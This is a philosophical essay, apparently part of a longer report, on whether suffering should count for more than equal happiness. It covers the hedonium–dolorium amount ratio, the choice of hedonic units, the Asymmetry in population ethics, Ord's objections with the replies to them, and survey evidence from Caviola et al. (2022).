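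Knutsson also separates amount from intensity. Dolorium is whatever gives the largest sum of pain per joule, and that sum might consist of an enormous number of mild pains rather than fewer agonies. Shulman's claim therefore doesn't imply that the worst pain and the best pleasure are equally strong. Anyone who gives extra moral weight to extreme agony needs to know how the pain is distributed, and H and D don't contain that information.

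The most direct disagreement with Shulman is Jacy Reese Anthis's *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018). Anthis thinks the dystopia someone could make with 100 joules would morally far outweigh the utopia they could make with the same energy. Among his reasons are that corporations seem to care more about downsides than upsides and that destroying things is generally easier than creating them. He also cites the capacities animals have evolved and his best guess about what planets optimised for dystopia and for utopia would look like.

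Anthis says he largely agrees with more optimistic people about the moral exchange rate between happiness and suffering, so this is mainly a claim about *a*. But most of his evidence comes from creatures and institutions shaped by competition, and Shulman argues that designed minds can escape that history. Anthis gives no figure and calls his views on these questions mostly intuitions. D = H seems a reasonable starting point, with a wide margin on either side, but nobody has measured anything that would narrow the margin.

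### One scale or two?

Shulman's default is quite natural if pleasure and pain are mirror images, but it needs a separate argument if they are different kinds of thing. The philosopher Adam Shriver argues in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that neuroscience favours the second view.

Part of his case is anatomical. Patients with damage to areas of the anterior cingulate cortex, or to fibres connected to it, still feel pain but no longer mind it. Damage to the insula can have a similar effect. The regions that increase pleasure when active lie elsewhere and include the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. People and animals with damage to the ventral pallidum lose the ability to feel pleasure.

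The other part concerns desire. In one experiment, people chose solutions containing a little morphine over salt water, even though they reported no extra pleasure from the drug. Rats with damage to their motivational system still showed enjoyment on their faces when given sugar, but made no effort to get it. Under a different manipulation, rats ate eagerly while their faces showed dislike. Wanting and enjoying can therefore occur separately. Shriver argues that suffering, however, can't occur without a desire for it to stop, and concludes that pleasure and pain contribute to well-being in different ways. He concedes that later findings could undermine this.

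The anatomical evidence doesn't rule out a common scale for pleasure and pain. A heater and a refrigerator work by different mechanisms, but one thermometer can measure the effects of both. There is no reason, however, to expect them to use the same energy per degree. Similarly, separate systems for pleasure and pain would weaken the presumption that H = D, though they wouldn't show which is larger.

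The evidence from brain imaging is less tidy than Shriver's picture. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) largely failed to classify brain responses as positive or negative, although separate groups of neurons within the same regions do seem to respond more to one or the other. The paper compares this with loudness, which matters a great deal to listeners even though the brain has no separate systems for loud and soft sounds. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee, Han and colleagues (2024) scanned volunteers' brains while giving them capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and chocolate fluid. They identified brain patterns for intensity, and for how good or bad the experience was, across both pleasure and pain. A shared signal for intensity would help in finding a common unit,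 though this evidence comes from human brains and fairly ordinary experiences.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen also compares pleasure to loudness in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (2012). Eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story feel nothing like each other, yet people rank them all as more or less pleasant. Moen explains this by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness, rather than as kinds of experience. Someone eating slice after slice of bread moves along this dimension from enjoyment through indifference to discomfort.

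Moen prefers this theory to the idea that an experience is pleasant because people want it. He argues that people want pancakes because they taste good, rather than the reverse. He also rejects the idea that pleasure is a separate sensation that accompanies the taste, because great pleasure would then distract people from what they are enjoying, when in fact it draws their attention to it.

Even if Moen is right, a single dimension isn't enough to determine *a*. Placing a headache below indifference and a good meal above it only ranks them. Saying that the headache is as far below indifference as the meal is above it requires measuring both distances.

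### The missing unit

Knutsson illustrates the difficulty with fear and pride. If a unit of fear is a "fearon" and a unit of pride is a "pridon", we can ask whether a joule can produce more fearons or more pridons. But we can't begin to answer until someone says how much fear makes a fearon and how much pride makes a pridon. He thinks the question about pleasure and pain has a similar problem and may turn out to be meaningless.

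The unit also has to be independent of value. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Christopher Woodard asks whether moving a man from −10 to −1 makes as much difference to his life as moving him from 1 to 10. If the numbers already measure how good or bad his life is for him, the two differences are equal by definition. The question is open only if the numbers measure amounts of pain and pleasure. Similarly, in R = *w* × *a*, if "equal amounts" means "amounts that matter equally", *w* is 1 for everybody, and all their ethical disagreements appear in *a*.

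In another essay, Knutsson argues that this may describe many actual disagreements. Two people might both say that equal amounts of happiness and suffering matter equally, but when asked to find someone as happy as a given person is miserable, one might pick a much happier person than the other does. They would seem to disagree about *w* when they actually disagree about *a*.

A scale needs a zero as well as a unit. Henry Sidgwick saw in *Methods of Ethics* (1907) that subtracting pain from pleasure requires a perfectly neutral feeling to count from. That feeling is hard to identify. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 volunteers the same moderate pain in two settings. The volunteers disliked it when the alternative was something milder, but rated it as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain.

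For artificial minds, the neutral point between suffering and happiness may be a matter of choice. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Brian Tomasik (2015) considers a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If it spends half its time at 0.3 and half at 0.9, a neutral point of 0.5 gives 0.2 of suffering to 0.4 of happiness, a suffering-to-happiness ratio of 0.5. A neutral point of 0.8 gives 0.5 of suffering to 0.1 of happiness, a ratio of 5. The program behaves identically in both cases, provided that it can't choose to stop existing.

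There are at least three candidates for the unit: how intense an experience feels, what people would trade for it, and how much energy it uses. In an example with invented figures, one person uses each unit to compare two futures. One future contains a large population in torment, and the other an equally large population in bliss for equally long. The person judges that an hour of the torment feels five times as intense as an hour of the bliss. They would want 100 hours of bliss to make up for one hour of torment, and they think the same rate is right for the world as a whole. An hour of either uses the same energy.

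| Unit | Amount ratio *a* | Moral weight *w* | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt intensity | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepted trade-off | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Energy used | 1 | 100 | 100 |

R is the same in every row because the person's view of the two futures hasn't changed. Combining *a* from one row with *w* from another gives the wrong R. Someone who takes *a* from the trade-offs and *w* from felt intensity gets 100 × 20 = 2,000, because the extra moral weight is counted twice. Taking *a* from energy instead gives 20, which leaves out the greater intensity of the torment. MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10 could be misused in the same way, so a modeller has to know which unit they apply to before multiplying them by anything.

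Felt intensity comes closest to the distinction *w* and *a* are meant to draw. Some psychologists believe that people can match the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, and Woodard suggests that they might match a pleasure to a pain in the same way, then multiply by duration. When he tried this with a warm bath and being cold, he suspected that his judgement of the amounts merely reflected how much he thought each mattered. In *Happiness Surveys*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed counting "just perceivable increments", the smallest changes in pleasure or pain a person can notice, and built a questionnaire around them.

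Knutsson doubts that Ng's unit would work for optimised hardware. A machine built to register as many noticeable differences as possible might pass through billions of tiny steps without ever suffering badly. It would contain vast amounts of pain by Ng's unit, but Knutsson thinks some people might see that total as an artefact of how the unit counts pain.

Trade-offs are easier to collect, but people's answers depend on when they are asked. Tomasik points out that a person being tortured might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, even if they would have calmly accepted the torture in exchange for that pleasure beforehand. An intense enough pleasure could distort choices in the opposite direction. An addict's willingness to risk HIV from a shared needle doesn't show that the drug brings more pleasure than the disease brings suffering. Comparing different minds is harder still. Shulman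 and Bostrom explain that the standard way of deriving utilities from choices fixes the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices.

Energy is the only one of the three that could be measured with a meter. But if a joule spent on pleasure and a joule spent on pain are equal amounts by definition, then H = D is also true by definition, and Shulman's claim no longer provides any information about minds. All the difficult questions, including how intense dolorium would feel, then have to be answered when setting *w*. Shulman suggests distinguishing ordinary utilitarians from those who give more weight to suffering by how they would trade hedonium against dolorium. Knutsson objects that two people could make different trades because they disagree about ethics or about what the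 hardware can do, and the trades alone wouldn't show which.

The gamble in the first section gives R without a unit because it compares whole futures. A unit is necessary only for splitting R into *w* and *a*, and it must be the same for both.

### Suffering as a by-product and suffering on purpose

Anthis lists many uses that powerful beings might have for weaker minds: labour, scientific experiments, war games, religion, revenge, threats against rivals, and sadism. In some of these, such as labour, suffering is a side effect, and owners would not use resources to make their workers suffer more than the work requires. But someone carrying out a threat wants suffering and so has a reason to produce it efficiently.

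The size of the difference is easiest to see with numbers. These are illustrative, because nobody knows what shares of its resources a future civilisation would use for anything. Let the good future spend half its energy on hedonium, and give the bad future the same total energy. If H = D, then

*a* = (share of energy spent on suffering minds × their efficiency) / 0.5,

where efficiency is the pain they feel per joule as a fraction of what dolorium would yield.

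Suppose a civilisation with little happiness of its own runs a miserable digital workforce on 1% of its energy. The workers' minds are mostly occupied by their jobs, so their efficiency is one-thousandth. Then *a* = 0.01 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. Someone with a *w* of 10 gets an R of 0.0002 and would need a *w* of 50,000 to reach an R of 1.

At a *w* of 10, hedonium running on just 0.01% of the energy would offset all of this future's suffering. If even a few inhabitants use more than that share for hedonium, the future as a whole is better than extinction, even though the workers are no better off.

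Suppose that a cruel ruler, or the winner of a war who is carrying out a threat, puts half of all energy into dolorium. The efficiency is 1, so *a* = 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, and R is 10 for the same person. That is 50,000 times as much suffering as in the workforce example. A factor of 50 comes from the larger share of energy, and a factor of 1,000 comes from producing suffering deliberately. Dolorium on just 1% of the energy would give an *a* of 0.02 and an R of 0.2. If Anthis is right that suffering takes less energy to produce than happiness, and D is ten times H, every *a* and R in this paragraph rises tenfold.

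By-products could be worse than the first example suggests. Anthis thinks punishment might motivate workers more strongly than reward, and Vinding expects competition could favour minds motivated by the most intense suffering possible. If a workforce used half the energy at one-hundredth efficiency, *a* would be 0.01, which is 500 times the earlier figure but still a hundredth of the figure for the ruler.

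The choice of good future affects the result just as much. Many people would prefer a varied civilisation to one that turns half its energy into hedonium, but minds in the varied civilisation might produce only a thousandth as much happiness per joule. Every value of *a* would then rise a thousandfold, to 0.02 for the first workforce and 1,000 for the ruler. Someone with this preference presumably values more than happiness, so the civilisation's friendship, knowledge and beauty have to count towards its goodness too. Leaving them out would make R far too high.

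## Should suffering count for more than equal happiness?

Two people who agree about the amount ratio can still disagree about R, because they may give suffering different moral weights. If an outcome contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, its value is

H − w × S.

On the symmetric view, held by Sidgwick and most other classical utilitarians, w is 1, so a unit of suffering is exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good. On the weighted view, w is above 1 but finite, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, but it takes more than an equal amount. The utilitarian version is usually called weak negative utilitarianism. Strong versions of negative utilitarianism give happiness no weight.

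Someone can give suffering extra weight without being a utilitarian. Knutsson cites the philosopher James Griffin, who in 1979 described a "Weak Negative Doctrine" on which people have obligations both to eliminate suffering and to promote happiness, but the obligation to promote happiness is weaker. Someone who accepts this doctrine can also care about rights, equality or virtue.

In what follows, a unit is an amount of feeling, meaning its intensity multiplied by its duration.

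### One climb at three weights

A hiker climbs a mountain. The cold and the blisters come to 10 units of suffering, and the view and the evening afterwards to 30 units of happiness. The climb is worth 30 − 10w, which is positive as long as w is below 3. In a second case, a porter bears the 10 units while carrying a client's bags, and the client gets the 30. (Assume the porter's wage is too low to make a difference.)

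| Moral weight of suffering | Happiness needed to offset 10 units of suffering | Hiker bears the pain and gets the pleasure | Porter bears the pain, client gets the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | −20 | −20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −970 | −970 |
| 1 within a life, 5 between lives | 10 within, 50 between | 20 | −20 |

Utilitarians get the same result in both cases because they add up happiness and suffering without regard to who experiences them. The last row describes someone who accepts the hiker's own trade-off but requires five times as much happiness as suffering when one person suffers for another's enjoyment.

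A constant weight of 100 is very demanding. The happiness of 33 such climbs wouldn't quite make up for the discomfort of one. Even if good boots cut the suffering to a single unit, the climb would be worth 30 − 100 = −70. And a life would need more than a hundred times as much happiness as suffering to be worth living.

If the suffering-filled future holds as much suffering as the good future holds happiness, these three weights give R values of 1, 5 and 100. Someone with a weight of 5 would need an 83% chance of the good future to choose the gamble over extinction.

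### Creating happy people is a separate question

In population ethics, the ethics of decisions about who will exist, philosophers often discuss a claim that sounds like the weighted view. This claim, the Asymmetry, is that we have reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one just because that person would be happy.

The claim that suffering counts for more than equal happiness is independent of the Asymmetry. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would contain 50 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness (w = 5), that life is worth 50 − 25 = 25, which is a reason to create it. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry sees no such reason, even if they give suffering and happiness equal weight in the lives of people who already exist.

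David Benatar defends a related position in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. His argument compares existing with never existing, so it gives no reason to think that a living person's pain counts for more than their pleasure.

MacAskill rejects the Asymmetry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also support the view that creating a flourishing one is good. A defender can answer that a person created to suffer has a complaint, while a happy person who was never created doesn't exist to have one.

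The Asymmetry can affect estimates of R far more than w. Nearly everyone in a good future has yet to be born. If people alive today would enjoy only a millionth of that future's happiness, and creating the people who would enjoy the rest adds no value, then the good future is worth a millionth of what it would otherwise be. With w and *a* both at 1, R is then a million. Anyone who accepts the Asymmetry should include it in the value of the good future. Raising w instead would distort every comparison between the happiness and suffering of people who exist anyway.

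### Is pain more urgent than pleasure?

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help". He saw no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. Most people would probably agree, but only some of the possible reasons for agreeing support a w above 1.

Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), points out that in Popper's example the person who is suffering is also worse off than the person who isn't. To separate suffering from being worse off, Ord asks whether it would be better to spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or to give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the second, or even hesitates, is moved at least partly by concern for the worst off. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit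 matters more the worse off its recipient is, can explain that concern without giving suffering any special status.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), Magnus Vinding objects that people who consider Ord's example of giving happiness to a wretched person will naturally imagine the happiness relieving some of that person's suffering. He proposes instead a choice between preventing extreme suffering in someone otherwise very well off and giving wretched people any number of isolated pleasures that relieve none of their suffering. He expects most people to choose to prevent the extreme suffering.

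Each example uses amounts of suffering and happiness that favour its author's view. Ord compares minor suffering with an unspecified amount of happiness, and Vinding compares extreme suffering with separate pleasures that may each be small. A fair test of w would compare equal amounts of suffering and happiness, preferably in the same life.

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a new drug that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents, with no drawbacks. If equal suffering and happiness mattered equally, giving someone this drug for an hour would be as important as giving them an anaesthetic for an hour of surgery. Mayerfeld thinks it would clearly be less important.

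Almost everyone would agree with Mayerfeld that sparing someone the pain of surgery without an anaesthetic matters more than giving someone an equally intense joy, but their reason might not be that suffering counts for more than equal happiness. Few people have felt a joy that intense. When asked to imagine one, they may picture something much milder, and so compare a large amount of pain with a smaller amount of pleasure. They may also be counting the lives an anaesthetic saves, since terrified patients refuse operations without one.

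One way to avoid the first problem is to start with a familiar pleasure and look for a pain to match. An enjoyable dinner with friends might be about as intense as a nagging toothache of the same length. It is much less obvious than in the surgical case whether an evening containing both, one after the other, would be worse than an evening of feeling nothing in particular. Woodard tried a similar comparison and couldn't reach a confident answer.

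Derek Parfit devised a case that can also test this intuition. A patient wakes in hospital, unsure whether a painful operation has already happened or is still to come. Either way, a drug erases the memory of the pain. Almost everyone would much rather the operation were over. If the pain is replaced with an equally intense joy that the patient will also forget, most people would rather the joy were still to come. But they would be only mildly disappointed to learn that it was over, whereas learning that the pain was still ahead would fill them with dread.

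This case also works with moderate feelings, so it depends less on imagining extremes. However, dread is itself unpleasant, and it may reflect how people face the future more than the value of what will happen to them. The case gives some support to the view that suffering counts for more than equal happiness, but it doesn't show how much more.

Another difficulty is that Popper's word "appeal" concerns what people should do. W. D. Ross, who was not a utilitarian, thought that only a substantially greater pleasure for one person could justify inflicting pain on another. Someone could accept this rule about inflicting harm and still think that pain is no worse, unit for unit, than pleasure is good. Woodard therefore recommends comparing outcomes without mentioning anyone who causes or prevents them. Estimating the value of the future requires this kind of comparison, so w shouldn't include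 a duty not to inflict harm.

Practical explanations don't belong there either. R. N. Smart, who coined the term "negative utilitarianism", suggested in 1958 that concentrating on suffering makes sense because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. His brother J. J. C. Smart added that Mill and Bentham might disagree about poetry but would agree on whether a visit to the dentist is better than chronic toothache. Woodard notes that neither brother cites any evidence. Psychologists have found that people predict fairly well whether they will like or dislike something, but are poor at predicting how strongly and for how long, and that this is true of both likes and dislikes.

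Ord thinks relieving suffering often does more good than adding happiness for the same resources. If he is right, even someone who weights suffering and equal happiness the same (w = 1) has good reason to concentrate on suffering. But a cost-effectiveness estimate already includes the cost of each improvement, so raising w for this reason would count the advantage twice.

### Pairs of goods and evils

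Thomas Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010) compares a range of goods with their opposites, including pleasure with pain and virtue with vice. Hurka uses the name "Moore-Mayerfeld view", after Mayerfeld and the philosopher G. E. Moore, for the idea that pain is a greater evil than pleasure is a good. Moore thought that pleasure had at most slight value in itself but that pain was a great evil.

Hurka raises the objection, which Knutsson largely accepts, that judgements of how intense a pain or pleasure is may just be judgements of how bad or good it is. If so, there would be no real difference between the view that suffering counts the same as equally intense happiness and the view that it counts for more. Hurka's examples suggest that intensity can be judged separately from value. People can easily see that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. A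 pain and a pleasure of similar intensity also seem to take up a similar amount of attention. But pain may have evolved to seize attention out of proportion to how it feels, so attention is at best a rough measure of intensity.

A single w can give the wrong R if pain counts for more than pleasure but other evils count only as much as the corresponding goods. Suppose the good future's value is 50 from pleasure and 50 from knowledge and friendship, while the bad future contains only 50 units of pain. If pain counts four times as much as pleasure, R is 4 × 50 / 100 = 2. If the bad future also contains 50 units of cruelty and betrayal, which get no extra weight, R is (200 + 50)/100 = 2.5. Applying the weight for pain to everything in the second case would give 4, which is far too high on these views.

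In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is worse than the best possible world is good. But he thinks the worst world is much less likely than the best one, since people often pursue good things because they are good and rarely pursue bad things because they are bad.

MacAskill's claim is that R is above 1 for the two extremes, and it doesn't follow that w is above 1. The worst world might contain more intense feeling than the best one, with each unit of suffering counting exactly as much as a unit of happiness. Shulman would question even that, because he expects engineered bliss to match engineered torment. Someone who shares MacAskill's judgement about the two worlds can use it directly as an estimate of R, without deciding how much of it comes from w. (His weights of 4 to 10 are a separate estimate.)

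### When one person's pleasure pays for another's pain

Popper thought pain could not be outweighed by pleasure, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". The quoted clause appeals to what philosophers call the separateness of persons. A hiker's enjoyment compensates her for her own blisters, but it does not compensate her porter for his.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve give an example in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). A healthy young woman learns that she will soon develop one of two conditions, with a 50% chance of each. The mild condition would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. The severe one would leave her in bed most of the time, able to sit up for only part of the day with help. She can take only one treatment, and has to take it before she knows which condition she will get. One treatment would cure the mild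 condition. The other would improve the severe one, so that she could sit up all day but would still need help to move around.

Suppose a woman has an equal chance of developing a severe condition or a mild one, and finds the treatments for the two equally attractive. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her could reasonably pick either. But if half of a group will develop the severe condition and the other half the mild one, they think the stranger should help those with the severe condition, even if everyone in the group finds the two treatments equally attractive. A trade that is acceptable within one life may therefore be unacceptable between different people's lives.

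This supports a distinction between the hiker and the porter, but it isn't clearly an argument for a higher w. Nobody in the example gains any pleasure, since both treatments relieve a disability. Many people would also object to taking 10 units of happiness from the porter to give the client 30, even if nobody suffered. The objection in both cases is to making some people worse off for the benefit of others.

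In the gamble against extinction, the people in the suffering-filled future would not enjoy the good one, so someone who uses a weight of 1 within lives and 5 between them should still use 5 when setting R. This case differs somewhat from the porter's because only one of the two futures will happen. If the bad one does, its victims will suffer because somebody took a risk, but there will be no happy client enjoying the result. Someone who objects only to using people might therefore choose a figure between 1 and 5.

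An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering describes a more radical view, on which creating an untroubled state in one place can't cancel a troubled state somewhere else. Vinding applies similar reasoning within a single life, arguing that a moment of suffering is bad and that a later moment of pleasure doesn't change what it was like. If that is right, no amount of happiness makes up for suffering, and the hiker's bargain fails as badly as the porter's. This reasoning supports a stronger view than the weighted one, because it implies that no finite w is high enough.

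### Ord's case against extra weight

Ord argues that the weighted view is incoherent. Its defenders need a common scale to say that a unit of suffering matters more than a unit of happiness, and Ord can think of only two. If the scale measures moral value, the units matter equally by definition. If it measures how much each feeling contributes to a person's well-being, the view has a consequence that he considers absurd.

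Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on well-being. Each person ends up 5 units better off. But at w = 3, the moral value of the change is 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so a change that benefits everyone counts as morally worse. Ord therefore says that the weighted view systematically harms people.

Woodard notes that this conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which an outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for none. He calls the objection powerful but not decisive, since some respected views about liberty and equality also conflict with the principle. But in Ord's example, well-being is the only thing at stake, so the improvement can't come at the expense of another value.

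Vinding and Knutsson both reply that Ord has overlooked a possible scale, felt intensity, which differs from both moral value and contribution to well-being. Suffering of a given intensity may be worse for the person who feels it than happiness of that intensity is good for them. If 5 and 10 are amounts of feeling, and w is 3 for the person as well as for the world, then the trade leaves everybody worse off, so there is no conflict with the Pareto principle. Knutsson also mentions the option of denying that anything has value for an individual, which few people would want to do.

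In a short video, Benthamite answers the charge of incoherence by using the number of elementary particles as the unit. The video compares the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles with the brain that would suffer most if built from the same number. This puts happiness and suffering on one scale, but like the energy unit, it doesn't indicate how the two brains' feelings compare in intensity.

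The appeal to felt intensity makes the weighted view coherent, provided that people can compare the intensity of a pleasure with that of a pain. If suffering is already worse for the person, a measure of well-being includes the extra weight. A modeller who then multiplied well-being by 5 would be using the version of the view that Ord's objection undermines.

Ord also argues that negative utilitarians have to welcome death. He says that on their view one's mother's death would be good, other things being equal, and the best healthcare system would save as few lives as possible, so governments should copy failed states.

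With a finite w, this depends on the life. A life with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering is worth living if w is below 5, so someone with a w of 2 can regret a death for the same reasons as anyone else. The symmetric view has the same implication for lives that contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson points out that it also seems to permit killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people replaced them. He and Vinding both find it hard to see how running hospitals badly would reduce suffering.

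Still, the objection makes very high weights harder to accept. Most people think most lives are worth living, and few would guess that those lives contain a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. A defender of high weights can reject the common opinion, or can keep w low for mild discomfort and raise it for agony. Woodard finds it more plausible that the weight rises gradually as someone becomes worse off than that it jumps at the neutral point. If the weight varies in this way, the w in an estimate of R depends on how severe the suffering in the bad future is, and it would be much higher for a future of torture than for one of boredom and minor aches.

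### Trades people make for themselves

If the extra weight applies to a person's own good, a w of 5 implies that the hiker is making a mistake. Ord thinks people make such trades constantly and are often right to. They go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, or stay hungry to see the end of a film.

Knutsson doubts that enduring discomfort at the gym or hunger during a film is a trade of suffering for happiness. A healthy person may never feel worse than neutral at the gym. Even if they do, exercise prevents poor sleep and illness later, so someone who cares only about suffering could still recommend it. Leaving the film early might cause more frustration than the hunger does.

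Knutsson gives a clearer example, in which someone takes part in a medical trial that makes them briefly ill, then spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it perfectly reasonable to call this imprudent.

The trade is bad, but it could easily be bad on the symmetric view too. If the illness causes 50 units of suffering and the better wine adds 2 units of happiness, the trade is bad at any weight on suffering (w) above 0.04. A trade can distinguish a w of 1 from a w of 5 only if it offers between one and five times as much happiness as suffering, as the climb does.

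Vinding adds that common behaviour, such as smoking, can be unwise. He also describes people who refuse the trade in Ord's example because they would rather go without 10 units of intense pleasure than endure 5 units of intense suffering. A symmetric utilitarian has to say that these people are wrong about their own good, and a weighted utilitarian has to say the same of the hiker, so neither can defend their view just by appealing to respect for people's choices.

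People's choices are still evidence, especially when they have experienced both the pain and the pleasure many times. An experienced hiker who keeps going back probably knows how much blisters hurt and how much she values the view. If the figures in the example are right, she seems to give suffering a weight below 3. But nearly all such evidence comes from mild or moderate pain. Hardly anyone repeatedly accepts agony for the sake of pleasure, so we can't use everyday trades to settle how much weight torture should get.

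### Why 5 and not 4?

A symmetric utilitarian can ask what justifies giving suffering extra weight. Equal weight seems natural, whereas a weight of 5 looks arbitrary. A dialogue on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, gives another argument for symmetry, which is that most components of pleasure can be obtained by "flipping the sign" of a component of pain.

Vinding replies that the claim that suffering matters as much as happiness is no clearer than the claim that it matters more. Knutsson argues that if happiness and suffering can only be measured on separate scales, nobody can draw the symmetric view's straight line on a graph either. Moore had already warned that "we have no reason whatever to assume" that ethical truths are symmetrical.

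If the unit is in doubt, these replies leave little reason to treat 1 as the default weight. But if the unit is felt intensity, the symmetric view has the simpler explanation: a feeling's strength determines how much it counts, whether it is good or bad. A defender of extra weight has to say what else matters. They might point out that to suffer is partly to want the suffering to end, while being content doesn't include a matching want for more pleasure. That is a reason to think w is above 1, but it doesn't establish a specific value such as 5. That value has to come from judgements about cases, and a range such as 2 to 5 would represent those judgements more accurately than a single number.

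### Could evolution explain the intuition away?

Shulman's evolutionary argument concerned the strength of human pains and pleasures, which affects *a*. The Center for Reducing Suffering also describes a version about moral weight, which holds that people fully acquainted with the extremes of both pleasure and suffering would give them equal weight. On this account, present intuitions come from people who have known terrible pain but never a pleasure to match it.

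Natural selection could also have distorted judgements about feelings that really are equal in intensity, by making animals work harder to avoid a pain than to get an equally strong pleasure. People with such motives would prefer Mayerfeld's anaesthetic to his joy drug even if suffering were no worse than equal happiness is good.

Vinding's earlier reply applies here, since an evolutionary explanation doesn't show that the true weight is 1. Evolution also explains why people think pain is bad at all, and hardly anyone concludes from this that pain isn't bad. A stronger urge to avoid pain might be part of what makes pain worse. Shriver's evidence that suffering always involves a desire for it to stop is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

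The explanation weakens some evidence more than the rest. Dread of surgery is the kind of reaction that natural selection would have strengthened, and it is also the case where the amounts of suffering and happiness are hardest to compare. Both problems are smaller for a calm judgement about a dinner and a toothache. Arguments for a weight of 100 are weakened most because they rely almost entirely on agony, while arguments for a weight of 2 or 3 can also use evidence from ordinary experience.

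## What do people say when asked to trade happiness against suffering?

Arguments about the moral weight of suffering rely heavily on how a few philosophers react to cases such as Mayerfeld's joy drug. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked members of the American public related questions in nine online experiments. They recruited most participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 35 to 45 cents each. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the nine samples add up to 4,776. The researchers then removed people who failed checks or rejected the premises, which left 4,191.

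### How happy does a world have to be?

In one experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some constantly feel something like falling in love, and the rest constantly feel something like torture. On average, participants said that 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. Other participants imagined a world where everyone alternates between the two states, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

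This is close to the gamble in the first section, with shares of people in place of probabilities. If value adds up across people, the same formula applies, and an answer of 76% means that one unhappy life counts as much as about three happy ones. This ratio combines the moral weight w with any difference in intensity, since torture may be more intense than falling in love.

Two more experiments tried to separate weight from intensity. One gave participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The other used only mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and the suffering were exactly equally intense, and that the people in this world would consider an hour of each, taken together, neutral.

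| Feelings in the imagined world | Average share that must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, like torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild and exactly equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

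The last row is the study's best estimate of w. The version about time gave an average of 60%, or a w of 1.5. Answers varied widely around both averages. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, a w of about 1. When both feelings were described as mild but not as equally intense, only 20% gave such answers. So some of the apparent extra weight on suffering probably comes from people imagining it as more intense than the happiness.

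Averaging percentages can also conceal extreme views. If three-quarters of a group said 51% and a quarter said 100%, the average would be 63%, which converts to a w of 1.7. Nobody in the group would hold that view, and no finite w would be high enough for a quarter of them. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, reports that one of two experts who evaluated the study made a similar complaint, calling it a fallacy to treat the average of differing moral positions as what "people believe".

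The other evaluator, Stijn Bruers, thinks the question may create the asymmetry. Participants had to say when a world becomes "overall positive". Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still require 60% of people to be happy before calling a world positive, and 60% to be unhappy before calling it negative, with a neutral zone in between. The experiment would record a w of 1.5 for that person. Asking half the participants when a world becomes "overall negative" would test this.

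A more serious problem is that the answers depended so little on intensity. If "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1, a symmetric utilitarian would need only 1% of people in extreme bliss to offset mild unhappiness in the rest, and 99% mildly happy people to offset extreme suffering in the rest. Participants said 62% and 82%. Taken at face value, the first answer gives suffering a weight of about 160 and the second a weight of about 0.05. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's implied w varies by a factor of about 3,600. Even if "mild" meant 10, it would vary by a factor of 36. Participants probably had a rough sense that a decent world should be mostly happy, and adjusted their answers only a little for the intensities described.

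### Adding one person

The asymmetry disappeared when the researchers asked about adding a single person. Participants imagined a million people in a neutral state and rated the effect of a newcomer from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Ratings averaged 5.06 for an extremely happy newcomer and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. A repeat with 369 participants gave similarly balanced ratings, whether the world began empty or with 10 billion people.

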